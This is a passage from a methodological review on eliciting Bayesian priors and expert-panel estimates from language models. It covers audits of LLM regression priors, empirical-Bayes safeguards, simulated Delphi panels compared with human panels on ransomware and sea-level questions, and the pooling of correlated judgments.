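Zou and Liu report that the language model's prior clearly helped for New York, helped marginally for the next two and hurt for the last. On the diabetes data, it cuts the error by 13% compared with the standard normal prior, but by very little compared with the best classical prior. AutoElicit used the same public diabetes data and also compared its priors with the standard normal, so some of its reported gains may have come from a weak baseline.

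The harm on the real California data also depends on how error is measured, because a few extreme test cases dominate the average. On test cases that resembled the training data, the language model's prior had the lowest error of all, at 0.686 against 0.705 for the best classical prior. Whether a sponsor would consider the prior helpful or harmful depends on how much the extreme cases matter to the decision.

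Zou and Liu devote much of their audit to where the models' knowledge came from. When they replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and "feature_2", Claude Opus 4.7 returned a standard normal curve for every coefficient, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave means at or near zero. Any benefit must therefore come from what the models associate with the names and descriptions. To rule out memorised records, Zou and Liu collected 1,434 house sales registered in New York in May and June 2026, after the models' training. Flash-Lite's prior helped on these too, though the advantage shrank to 2.2% with 50 observations and vanished with 100. The model could still have remembered that large homes in New York cost more, but a human expert would contribute the same kind of knowledge.

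In another test, Zou and Liu gave the New York columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. The prior followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffled versions. One deliberately mismatched prior made predictions 10% worse than the standard normal prior. A labelling mistake in a model's input can therefore carry over into the prior.

They also wrote three problems based on known formulas, such as pressure loss along a pipe, without showing the formula to the model. The prior had the right sign for every feature that mattered and a mean of exactly zero for every feature that did not, but the effect sizes were inaccurate. This suggests that a model's prior is more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its strength.

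Zou and Liu found that the models tended to report a feature's overall association with price instead of its regression coefficient, which is part of the trouble with size. The coefficient for the number of rooms is the effect of an extra room in a house of the same size and location. Large houses have more rooms and cost more, so rooms and price are strongly associated even if dividing the same space into more rooms adds little value. Explaining the difference in the prompt and giving the model all the correlations between the features hardly helped. A human expert could easily make the same mistake, but a facilitator would have a chance to notice it during the discussion. The two models also made largely the same errors, so using the second one gave little protection.

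For a broader test, Zou and Liu fixed a rule for selecting data sets before they looked for any, and it gave them 18 problems. With 20 observations, Flash-Lite's priors beat the best classical method on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and performed about the same on eight. On the other four they were worse, by 9%, 14%, 18% and 57%. Two of those four used artificial data whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated, so the data sets are partly to blame, though an analyst with a badly documented problem could be in the same position.

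### When an informative prior beats a flat one

Zou and Liu use a classical result to explain why the same kind of prior can help or harm. The result separates an estimate's error into bias and variance. Bias is systematic error, for instance from a prior that pulls the estimate towards a wrong value. Variance is random error from having few observations. A flat prior adds no bias but leaves all the variance. An informative prior reduces the variance but adds bias, so it helps if the reduction is larger than the square of the bias.

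In the simplest case, where the features are unrelated to each other, a formula gives the answer for each coefficient. Let n be the number of observations, σ² the variance of the noise in the data, τ the prior's standard deviation and δ the distance between the prior's mean and the true value. The average squared error is

(σ⁴δ² + nσ²τ⁴) / (σ² + nτ²)²

with the informative prior and σ²/n with the flat one. The informative prior is at least as good when

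n × (δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ².

A prior helps at any number of observations if δ² is at most 2τ², which means its mean is within about 1.4 of its own standard deviations of the truth. If the mean is further away, the prior helps only while n is below σ²/(δ² − 2τ²).

Suppose σ = 1 and an informative prior has τ = 0.3 and a mean that is off by 0.5. With 10 observations, this prior gives a squared bias of 0.069 and a variance of 0.022, for a mean squared error of 0.092 after rounding. The flat prior has no bias and a variance of 0.100, so its error is slightly higher. The table adds other cases.

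| Prior | Squared error, 10 observations | Squared error, 40 observations | Beats the flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.100 | 0.025 | |
| Mean off by 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.023 | Always |
| Mean off by 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.027 | Up to 14 observations |
| Mean off by 1.0 | 0.299 | 0.063 | With 1 observation only |

The formula also shows why overconfidence is harmful. If the model had stated τ = 0.1 with its mean off by 0.4, the prior would no longer always help. It would do worse than the flat prior from the eighth observation on, because such a small τ gives too much weight to a mean four standard deviations from the truth.

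An analyst cannot apply the rule directly, because δ depends on the true value, which the study is meant to estimate. The rule also compares the informative prior only with a flat one, and the audit shows that classical methods can outperform a flat prior.

### Letting the data decide how far to trust the prior

The data can give a rough idea of δ, however. Zou and Liu keep the model's means but ignore its stated standard deviations. They decide how tightly to hold to the means by choosing the τ that makes the observed data most probable, a long-established technique called type-II maximum likelihood or empirical Bayes.

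In the simple case with unrelated features, the calculation is short. The analyst first estimates every coefficient from the data alone and works out G, the average squared gap between these estimates and the model's means. Even if the model's means were perfect, random noise would produce an average gap of about σ²/n. Only the excess counts against the prior, so

τ² = G − σ²/n, or zero if this is negative.

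The final estimate moves from the model's mean towards the data's estimate by the fraction 1 − (σ²/n)/G. With 20 observations and σ = 1, noise accounts for a gap of 0.05. If G is 0.06, the prior agrees well with the data, and the estimate moves 17% of the way. If G is 0.5, the prior is clearly off, and the estimate moves 90% of the way.

Zou and Liu tested this protection on a made-up problem with random true coefficients, so that sensible expectations about the features would be wrong. Using the model's own standard deviations raised the error score by 0.095 above that of the standard normal prior, while using the data's τ raised it by 0.023. In the worst of the 18 selected problems, about the properties of simulated pollen grains, switching to the data's τ cut the excess error from 57% to 2%. But on the three data sets where the prior had helped, the model's own standard deviations gave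 errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than the data's τ did.

They also tried an all-or-nothing rule that uses the prior only if its means are closer to a first estimate from the data than zero is. This was less safe, because it used a harmful prior about air quality every time and in the worst case did 13.9% worse than the best available option. A mixture of the model's prior and a vague one, weighted by how well each predicts the data, was never more than 7.5% worse.

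### With no data, nothing corrects the prior

All of these safeguards compare the prior with observations, so none of them works without data. G cannot be calculated, no value of τ fits better than another, and the mixture weights stay where the analyst set them. With n = 0, the rule about bias and variance becomes 0 ≤ σ², which is true however wrong the prior is. Any prior then beats a flat one, but only because a flat prior with no data leaves every value open.

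More answers from language models cannot fill the gap. Zou and Liu point out that if all models share an error, their answers depend only on the sum of the true value and the error. A true value of 10 with a shared error of 5 produces the same answers as a true value of 15 with no error, so no method of combining the answers can distinguish the two cases.

For the pollen problem, 20 observations removed almost all the harm from the prior. Without them, the analyst would have had a mean, a standard deviation and a sentence of explanation for each coefficient, in the same format as for the problems where the prior was good.

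The remaining option is to borrow evidence from similar questions. Gong and Castro Fernandez used 300 known correlations to set the width for 2,096 others, which worked because all of them were correlations from similar sources. Someone who wants a prior for the success rate of an untried attack has no such collection. OpenEstimate's figure of five observations would apply only if the model's errors about attacks resembled its errors about salaries and cholesterol. Even between those two fields, the share of questions on which o4-mini beat an estimate from five records differed by a factor of two.

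## Can a panel of language models stand in for a panel of experts?

Human elicitations guard against one expert's mistakes by asking several experts and letting them see one another's reasons. Researchers have begun to do the same with simulated panels, in which several runs of one or more language models answer in place of the experts. The most direct evidence on whether this works comes from Lorenz and Fritz, who used their Scalable Delphi protocol to repeat three studies that human panels had already completed.

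### How Scalable Delphi works

The protocol follows a two-round human Delphi study, but a language model fills every role:

1. The analyst writes a briefing with the question, the evidence and the assumptions. Every panelist gets the same briefing.
2. A program sets up five panelists by giving one model five personas. For questions about cyberattacks, these are a defensive security specialist, an analyst of malicious software, a researcher on AI security, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona comes with a career history and a style of reasoning.
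3. Each panelist gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, without seeing the other answers.
4. The mediator, also a language model, receives the answers without names. It summarises the spread, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement, but recommends no value.
5. Each panelist reads the summary, then revises or confirms the estimate with a short justification.
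6. A program combines the final answers. It takes the mean of single numbers, the median when a few very high answers could distort the mean, and Cooke's equally weighted average when the panelists have given quantiles.

In symbols, the estimate of panelist j in round r is

q(j, r) = M(Q, E, πⱼ, Fᵣ₋₁)

where M is the language model, Q the question, E the evidence, πⱼ the persona and Fᵣ₋₁ the mediator's summary of the previous round. There is no summary in the first round, so the panelists differ only in their personas and in the element of chance when a model generates text. Members of a human panel have also read different papers and worked on different cases.

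Lorenz and Fritz ran panels with two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They compared these panels with human panels, which most directly tests whether models can replace experts. They also tested the model panels on questions with known answers and checked how the estimates changed when they withheld evidence.

### Probabilities with a known starting point

One comparison uses the cybersecurity workshop from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The experts estimated the probability that attackers with help from an AI system would succeed at one step of an attack. The organisers described the AI's capability using five puzzles from Cybench, a collection of 40 security exercises. For each puzzle, the experts imagined an AI that could solve that puzzle and all easier ones, but nothing harder. They knew that the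 researchers put the probability at 25% without AI.

The two human panels that answered these questions disagreed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from human panel A by only 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, mostly because Opus's estimates were higher. All four panels gave higher probabilities for a more capable AI, rising from 27–34% for the easiest puzzle to 38–82% for the hardest. The models cannot have copied the answers, because their training data ended before the workshop paper came out in March 2025.

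GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to panel A than panel B was. But because GPT-5.1 was close to panel A and the two panels were far apart, it must have been at least 11.6 points from panel B on average. Opus 4.1 was generally above panel A, which was generally above panel B, so Opus 4.1 was probably about 29 points from panel B. If the organisers had recruited only panel B, neither model would have looked like a good substitute.

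The known starting point also makes agreement easier. A panel that ignored the AI and always answered 25% would have been within 9 points of everyone on the easiest puzzle. Lorenz and Fritz found the same pattern in all three comparisons, with the simulated panels close to the human medians near a known baseline and further from them as the questions moved away from it.

On one puzzle, the models estimated 51% to 61% and the humans 30% to 39%. Cybench measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, and experts in the workshop had pointed out that the time for this puzzle made it look harder than it was. Lorenz and Fritz think this may explain the models' higher estimates. If so, the humans corrected for a flaw in the materials that the simulated experts missed.

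### Counts without a ceiling

The second comparison covers more kinds of quantity. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to take part. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, or 50 estimates, with a second round after a discussion. The worksheet gave a starting figure for a world without AI, and the experts judged how far AI would raise it.

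Lorenz and Fritz found that their simulated panels stayed near the human medians for the probabilities, but not for the number of criminal groups or how often each group attacks. The table gives the final medians for the most capable AI. The last row is the product of the two medians, a rough measure of the total.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups carrying out such attacks | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
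| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's estimates were fairly close to the humans', but Opus 4.1's implied 13 times as many attacks as the human panel and 19 times as many as GPT-5.1. Two panels can diverge more on counts than on probabilities, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The human experts also disagreed more about counts.

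Readers cannot tell from the written reasons which model is more believable. Both simulated panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and the limited number of victims worth attacking. But in the first round, GPT-5.1's panel estimated that the number of groups would increase by a factor of about 2.7, while Opus 4.1's panel estimated a factor of about 18. Lorenz and Fritz had another language model sort 1,862 written reasons from the human and simulated panels by 11 patterns of argument. After accounting for the panel and the question, these patterns explained less than an additional 2% of the variation in the estimates. A reader can therefore find an explanation sensible without learning much about whether its estimate is too high.

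### The ransom question

The largest gap on a sum of money had a clearer cause, the ambiguity from the earlier example of pretesting. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks, which could include victims who pay nothing. This led four of the five panelists in each simulated panel to start from $165,000, while the human experts all started from $550,000, the figure for victims who pay.

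Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran the panels again. The table shows the first-round medians, in thousands of dollars.

| | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, clearer wording | 575 | 700 |
| Opus 4.1, original wording | 175 | 575 |
| Opus 4.1, clearer wording | 575 | 1,000 |

Clearer wording removed the gap at the low end for both models and nearly all of it at the high end for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.1's estimates still rose more steeply than the humans' estimates, as they did for the counts. The original wording had hidden this difference because Opus 4.1's low starting point partly offset its steep rise, leaving its estimate for the most capable AI fairly close to the human median.

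Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the reasoning traces, the text that some models produce while working towards an answer. GPT-5.1 mentioned the inconsistency in the worksheet in all five of its traces. A human expert could have asked the organisers what they meant, but the protocol has no step for that, so each panelist chose an interpretation and went on. Opus 4.1 did not mention the calculation in its written reasons. The mediator read only those reasons, which described modest improvements in the attackers' methods.

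The discussion round then made one of the panels worse. Opus 4.1's defensive security specialist had started from $550,000 and answered $575,000. After a summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, the specialist cut its answer to $275,000, citing its position as an outlier. GPT-5.1's specialist was in the same position but kept its estimate, on the grounds that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

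Human experts misunderstand questions too. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the risk modellers writes that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. But nine people are likely to misread a question in several ways, which a facilitator can notice. With both models, four of the five simulated experts made the same choice, which looked like agreement within the panel.

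### The ice sheets again

For their third comparison, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ice-sheet study of Bamber and colleagues with simulated glaciologists, including a specialist in Greenland's glaciers and a computer modeler. The simulated panelists answered the same questions as the human experts, giving quantiles for three ice sheets, two warming paths and four dates from 2050 to 2300. Lorenz and Fritz had 14 usable workbooks from the human experts and repeatedly drew five at random to match the size of the simulated panels.

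For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels had a median of about 6.5 centimetres of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 12. Lorenz and Fritz describe the models as tracking the human medians at near-term dates and diverging later. That is fair in absolute terms, since the 2050 gap was only about 5.5 centimetres, but an engineer who relied on a simulated panel would have planned for about half the contribution that the glaciologists expected. For 2300, GPT-5.1 was still near half the human figure, while Opus 4.1 had closed the gap and was 2.6 times higher than GPT-5.1.

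The human study appeared in 2019, so both models may have been trained on its results. But their 2050 medians were so far from the published ones that the models do not seem to have simply repeated them. Nobody knows yet whether the glaciologists' estimates or the models' will be closer to the truth.

Lorenz and Fritz also used the ice sheets to show how a panel can take in new evidence. They added satellite and other observations from after 2018 to the briefing and ran GPT-5.1's panel again. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%, and the figure for 2300 under high warming went from 118 to 94 centimetres. In the new observations, each ice sheet had added only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres more than its earlier trend implied, which is within measurement error of zero. The 24-centimetre cut to the 2300 estimate is probably too large, since two to five years of ordinary ice loss reveal little about how the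 ice would behave in a much warmer world. Lorenz and Fritz wanted to show that a panel can be rerun, and they do not claim that the size of the change is right.

### Simulated experts in a working risk model

Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts to fill in their own models. Their nine attack scenarios needed thousands of estimates, but the human panel covered only one scenario. For the other eight, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas. The model first worked out what abilities an AI would need to solve a given puzzle, then made an initial estimate, examined what its range implied, and gave a final answer. They ran only one round because a second had not noticeably changed the quality of the estimates in early trials.

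The ransomware scenario allowed a comparison between the simulated experts and the nine humans. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. These errors multiply, so underestimating the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack by half each gives a total damage of one eighth the correct value. In some cases, the human estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times that implied by the simulated panel's.

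Murray and colleagues call the simulated experts more conservative. In safety work, however, conservative estimates usually overstate risk, and these understated it if the humans were right. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the same exercise, Opus 4.1 erred in the opposite direction. The prompts were different, but both models came from Anthropic and appeared within months of each other. An analyst who picked one of them could not have known which kind of error to expect.

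The simulated answers were also less consistent. A hypothetical AI that can solve a harder puzzle can always solve the easier ones too, so estimates of attackers' success should never fall as the puzzles get harder. For some quantities, the simulated experts' estimates did fall. Murray and colleagues suspect that the model's estimates depended on how relevant each puzzle looked to the attack. The humans had seen all the puzzles together, which may have helped them stay consistent. But some of them also made mistakes. One gave a figure a third of the starting value, apparently without taking that value into account, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

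The use of simulated experts rests partly on an earlier technical report by Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI, the organisation behind the risk models. Murray and colleagues summarise its four tests in their methodology paper. The simulated experts could tell from descriptions which Cybench puzzles were harder. Their estimates of how much AI helps attackers generally rose with the difficulty of the puzzle. The estimates also moved in the right direction when the researchers described a stronger attacker or a better-defended target. The trends in the estimates and the reasons given for them closely matched those of one of two human groups. In a further test by Murray and colleagues, estimates based on two sets of security exercises were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

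All of these except the comparison with humans are tests of coherence, and a panel whose estimates were consistently three times too high could pass them. The comparison with humans is also weaker than it sounds, because the simulated experts could match either of two human groups. According to the ransomware study, they resembled the more conservative humans, whereas GPT-5.1 was close to the workshop panel with the higher estimates. Jackson and colleagues similarly regard the estimates in the Quarks report as coherent and plausible in direction, but not as shown to be accurate.

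As a safeguard in this project, a cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible ones. In a separate trial with twelve probabilities for a world without AI, the researchers secretly changed three, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert who reviewed them objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the trial involved one person and three planted errors, in a setting with historical data. For AI capabilities that do not exist yet, a reviewer has less to compare the numbers with. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

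### Personas change the voice more than the number

Both projects use personas to imitate the variety of a human panel. Murray and colleagues had a language model write detailed profiles, such as one of a specialist in simulated attacks who has worked for large companies and judges methods by what succeeds in practice. Another group's earlier study had used 50 short profiles, but Murray and colleagues settled on five because 50 would have cost too much.

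The personas have only a modest effect on the estimates. In the ransomware exercise, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on the two models differed by 4.8 points. The mediator's summary nearly closed the gap between personas but not the gap between models. On the workshop questions, they replaced the five security specialists with five identical "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in predicting events. The average estimates changed by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, whereas the two human panels differed by 16.6 points. Selby and colleagues also found, with older models, that the choice of model mattered more than the role it played.

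Personas have a clearer effect on the wording. None of the human experts in the ransomware study mentioned their role or background in their reasons, but GPT-5.1's panelists did so 19% of the time and Opus 4.1's 10%. A report full of phrases such as "from a defender's perspective" may lead readers to think that several specialists have examined the question, when the panelists differ mostly in style.

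A description also cannot recreate a particular person. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi studies?*, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier, failed attempt to use AI to clone individual panel members who might be unable to attend later rounds.

### Why agreement among repeated runs proves little

Pantanowitz and colleagues repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had rated 180 questions about the role of AI in pathology in 2030 on a scale from 1 to 7. The experts reached consensus on 141 questions (78.3%), meaning that the middle half of the ratings lay within one point. The researchers then put the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, all available in 2024. Each model answered every question five times, with no personas and no feedback between rounds.

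All the models reached consensus more often than the experts, on 83% to 100% of the questions. Llama 3, run at a temperature of 0, agreed with itself on all 180 questions, including the 39 on which the experts had remained divided. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and at 0 a model gives almost the same answer each time. Llama 3's ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46.1% of the questions.

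The arithmetic explains why. Suppose that the true value is 40%, that a model's answers centre on 20%, and that they vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. If b is the bias, σ the standard deviation and m the number of runs, the average squared error of the mean is

b² + σ²/m

With one run, the typical error is √(400 + 25), or 20.6 points. Averaging five runs reduces it only to 20.1, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 20.0. The standard deviation of the mean shrinks from 5 points to 2.2 and then to 0.5, so the result looks more precise but stays centered on the wrong value. The spread between runs measures σ, not the bias b. Lowering the temperature reduces σ further, so the runs agree more often without giving the model any new information.

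Human experts can also share a bias, and the 24 pathologists may have been wrong about 2030. But agreement among people with separate careers may reflect separate evidence, whereas five runs of one model draw on the same training.

Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that more agreement among a model's answers shows internal consistency, not validity. They are more hopeful about higher temperatures, at which the models' ratings were statistically closer to the experts'. Part of this improvement may be an artefact, because a difference is harder to detect when the answers are more scattered. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 barely changed how often GPT-4o's median rating equalled the experts', from 46.1% of questions to 46.7%.

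Asking models from different developers is a better check, but they can agree and still differ from the specialists. In August 2026, Marchi and Corbetta asked five current models to rank ten risks of using AI in interventional pulmonology, which treats lung disease with instruments passed into the airways or chest (*Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, 2026). Every model gave its top two places to inaccurate AI or to doctors' excessive trust in it. The loss of doctors' own skills appeared on all five lists, but never above third place. In the researchers' earlier survey, 118 specialists from ten countries had rated it the highest priority for research. The contrast is only suggestive, because the survey was about loss of skills, and a research priority is not the same as a ranking of risks.

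### What replacement would gain and lose

Simulated panels are much faster and cheaper than human ones. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model. GPT-5.1's simulated panel answered the ransomware questions in 11 minutes for $11, and Opus 4.1's took as long and cost $76. These figures exclude the work of building the risk model, finding the starting figures and writing the worksheets, which the human studies had already done.

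The low cost of querying models also makes new kinds of analysis possible. An analyst can vary one assumption and see which estimates change, or repeat the elicitation when new evidence arrives, while a human panel seldom meets again. A fresh run of a model also starts without its earlier answers, which a human expert would remember.

But being able to rerun a panel also makes it possible to steer the result. Lorenz and Fritz looked into the ransom question because their panels' estimates were far from the human answer, and they reran it with clearer wording until the gap closed. The correction was legitimate, and they documented it. Without the human answers, the simulated panel would have reported about $200,000 with four of five panelists in agreement, and there would have been no obvious reason to check. An analyst with no human panel could also keep adjusting the briefing until the estimate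 looked reasonable, and the result would then just reflect the analyst's own prior.

Even if language models matched human experts perfectly, the match might come from their training data, which includes papers, reports and interviews in which experts express their views. If a field shares a mistaken belief, a model trained on its publications will probably repeat it and then agree with a panel from that field as closely as if both were right. Testing models on studies published after their training rules out copied answers, but not mistaken beliefs learned from the field. Jackson and colleagues likewise describe such estimates as reflecting the training data and later refinement, and as open to bias or manipulation.

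The pathology study may be an example of this. Llama 3 at temperature 0 gave higher ratings than the experts on 48.9% of the questions, where a higher rating meant a more positive view of AI's future in the field. Pantanowitz and colleagues suspect that the models drew on the optimism of the published literature and missed practical obstacles that laboratory staff know about. This explanation is untested and the models were old, but newer models also learn mainly from what people have written.

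Human experts read the same literature, so some of their agreement has the same origin. But they can also draw on unpublished experience, such as a clinician's memory of her own patients or an investigator's knowledge of attacks that the victims never reported. How much a simulated panel loses therefore depends on the question. The loss may be small if the briefing contains nearly everything relevant and the task is to weigh it, but it could be large if the organisers are consulting experts because the evidence is not in print.

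Jackson and colleagues point out that policymakers may also distrust a simulated panel even where it matches or beats human forecasters, because human judgment has an institutional authority that software lacks. Some of this distrust is reasonable, since officials can question a human expert about an estimate and hold that person to account, while a persona has no reputation to lose.

Current evidence best supports using simulated panels to estimate the many step-by-step probabilities in a large risk model, where a sound baseline exists and human and simulated estimates have been similar. Human experts would then have time for the few open-ended quantities that most affect the total. In the ransomware model, those would include the number of attackers and how often they attack, where switching between two language models changed the result by a factor of 19.

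## How should the judgments of several models and people be combined?

Suppose a risk team has the three ransomware estimates from the previous section, which range from about 8,000 to 158,000 attempted attacks a year, and needs one distribution for its risk model. It can pool the estimates, which means combining their distributions by a fixed rule. The result depends on the rule, the weights and how much the judgments rely on the same evidence.

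### Linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is the weighted average that Cooke's classical model uses, with fᵢ(x) for source i's density and wᵢ for its weight:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities instead:

f(x) ∝ Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ

A logarithmic pool is a geometric average when its weights add up to 1 and a plain product when every weight is 1.

Suppose two experts estimate the percentage of attacks that succeed. Both give a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, but one has a mean of 20 and the other a mean of 40.

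| | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 20 | 5.0 | 10.2 to 29.8 |
| The other expert | 40 | 5.0 | 30.2 to 49.8 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 30 | 11.2 | 11.8 to 48.2 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights of ½ | 30 | 5.0 | 20.2 to 39.8 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights of 1 | 30 | 3.5 | 23.1 to 36.9 |

The linear pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances (25) plus the variance of their means (100), so the pool widens as their means move apart. Its curve has two peaks and is only about a quarter as high at 30 as at the peaks. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 30, a value both experts consider unlikely. Each gives a probability of only 27% to the interval in the last row. If the second expert's mean were 60 instead of 40, the linear pool's standard deviation would rise to 20.6, while the logarithmic pool's would stay the same.

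The choice matters even more for rare events. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 10%. The linear pool gives 5%. The logarithmic pool gives 1% with weights of ½, and 0.01% with weights of 1, which is lower than either expert's figure because each low probability counts as fresh evidence against the disaster. If any expert gives a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, whatever the others say. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes comparisons of several rules for pooling language models' forecasts, including the median, the geometric mean and a rule based on log odds. Such comparisons can show which rule is most accurate because the outcomes eventually become known. For a disaster that has never happened, the analyst has to choose between 5% and 1% by argument.

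Either pool can use performance weights like those in Cooke's model. Hanea and Nane also describe item weights, which use each expert's information score on the individual question, so an expert counts for more on questions where their range is narrow. Item weights make sense for people who widen their ranges when they know less, but they would be a poor choice for GPT-4o's correlations because the stated standard deviation was nearly always 0.1.

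### What 20 judgments are worth

Multiplying distributions is correct when each one is based on separate evidence. If two doctors have followed separate groups of 50 patients, their combined knowledge covers 100 patients, and the product of their distributions is rightly narrower than either distribution. If both have read the same study of 50 patients, the product counts every patient twice.

Zou and Liu state the general result for a logarithmic pool in which every source has a weight of 1. If each source's mean equals the true value plus an independent error whose size matches the source's stated uncertainty, and the analyst has no prior opinion, the pool is exactly the correct posterior. With K equally precise sources, its variance is 1/K of a single source's. But if the errors also share a fixed bias, the pooled mean approaches the truth plus the bias as K grows, while the stated variance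 keeps shrinking, so the probability that the pool's credible interval contains the truth falls towards zero.

Errors can also be dependent to different degrees. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judgments' errors, and suppose that all the errors have the same variance. The average of N judgments is then as accurate as that of

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 judgments with a correlation of 0.95, this is 20 / 19.05, or about 1.05.

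Suppose each judgment is typically off by 10 percentage points. An analyst who assumes the 20 judgments are independent divides 10 by √20 and reports a standard deviation of 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of 4.4 points on either side of the average. But the average is typically off by about 9.8 points, so a correct 95% interval would extend 19.1 points each way. The reported interval contains the truth only about 35% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

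| Correlation between errors | Independent judgments that 20 are worth | How often the reported 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 38% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 35% |

Adding correlated judgments makes the reported interval less reliable if the analyst treats them as independent. A thousand judgments with a pairwise correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones, but the analyst's 95% interval would contain the truth only about 5% of the time.

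### How strongly language models' errors correlate

Zou and Liu found that the errors of language models' means for regression coefficients correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from repeated draws, different vendors or reworded prompts. Averaging 20 draws from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite brought the estimate no closer to the truth than a single draw. On the diabetes data, the share of true coefficients inside the logarithmic pool's 90% intervals fell from 76% with one draw to 10% with 20. On the partly simulated California data, it fell from 42% to zero. Coverage did not collapse in this way for a normal curve with the linear pool's mean and variance.

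This is a problem for automated methods that treat each run as an independent judgment. AutoElicit combines the priors from its 100 wordings in a mixture, which is a linear pool, so it at least avoids false precision. *LLM-Prior*, which turned remarks about a coin into distributions, also proposes combining several agents' priors with a logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool did beat the wider alternative on the diabetes data, where Claude's means were already close to the truth. An overconfident pool does well when its centre is right, but an analyst without data cannot know whether it is.

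The correlations may be lower for other quantities. On the California data, much of the shared error came from the models confusing overall associations with regression coefficients. When Zou and Liu removed that part, the correlations between models fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. On a made-up problem with random coefficients, the correlations stayed at 0.96 or higher even after they removed it.

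Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found much the same in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small models that anyone can download. About 91% of the variance in a model's errors came from its average error on each question, which all its answers to that question share. Thirty answers from one model were worth 1.10 independent ones. Averaging them cut the error by a median of 1.7%, while averaging unbiased answers would have cut it by at least 74%.

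The answers scattered independently around the model's average for each question, and that average was wrong. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, switching at around two million, but this tendency explained only about 17% of the shared error. The models had little room to reason before answering, so stronger models might do better.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

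The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Spiro measures a forecast's error against an outcome of 0 or 1, which by itself raises the correlation between forecasters' errors. Two forecasters who hover around 50% and vary independently by about 10 points would have errors that correlate at 0.96, because both miss by about half in the same direction, whichever way the event turns out. When the quantity is a latent success rate, the relevant error is the distance from the true rate. Those errors could be much less correlated, though nobody can measure this directly.

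### Mixing different models

If repeated runs add so little, an analyst might ask different models instead. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the possible gain with an identity for squared errors:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose two models forecast 60% and 80% for an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 points from their mean of 70%, so the second term, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.01. The mean forecast therefore has a squared error of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. This is lower than the models' average error, as it always is when the forecasts differ, but higher than the better model's error of 0.04.

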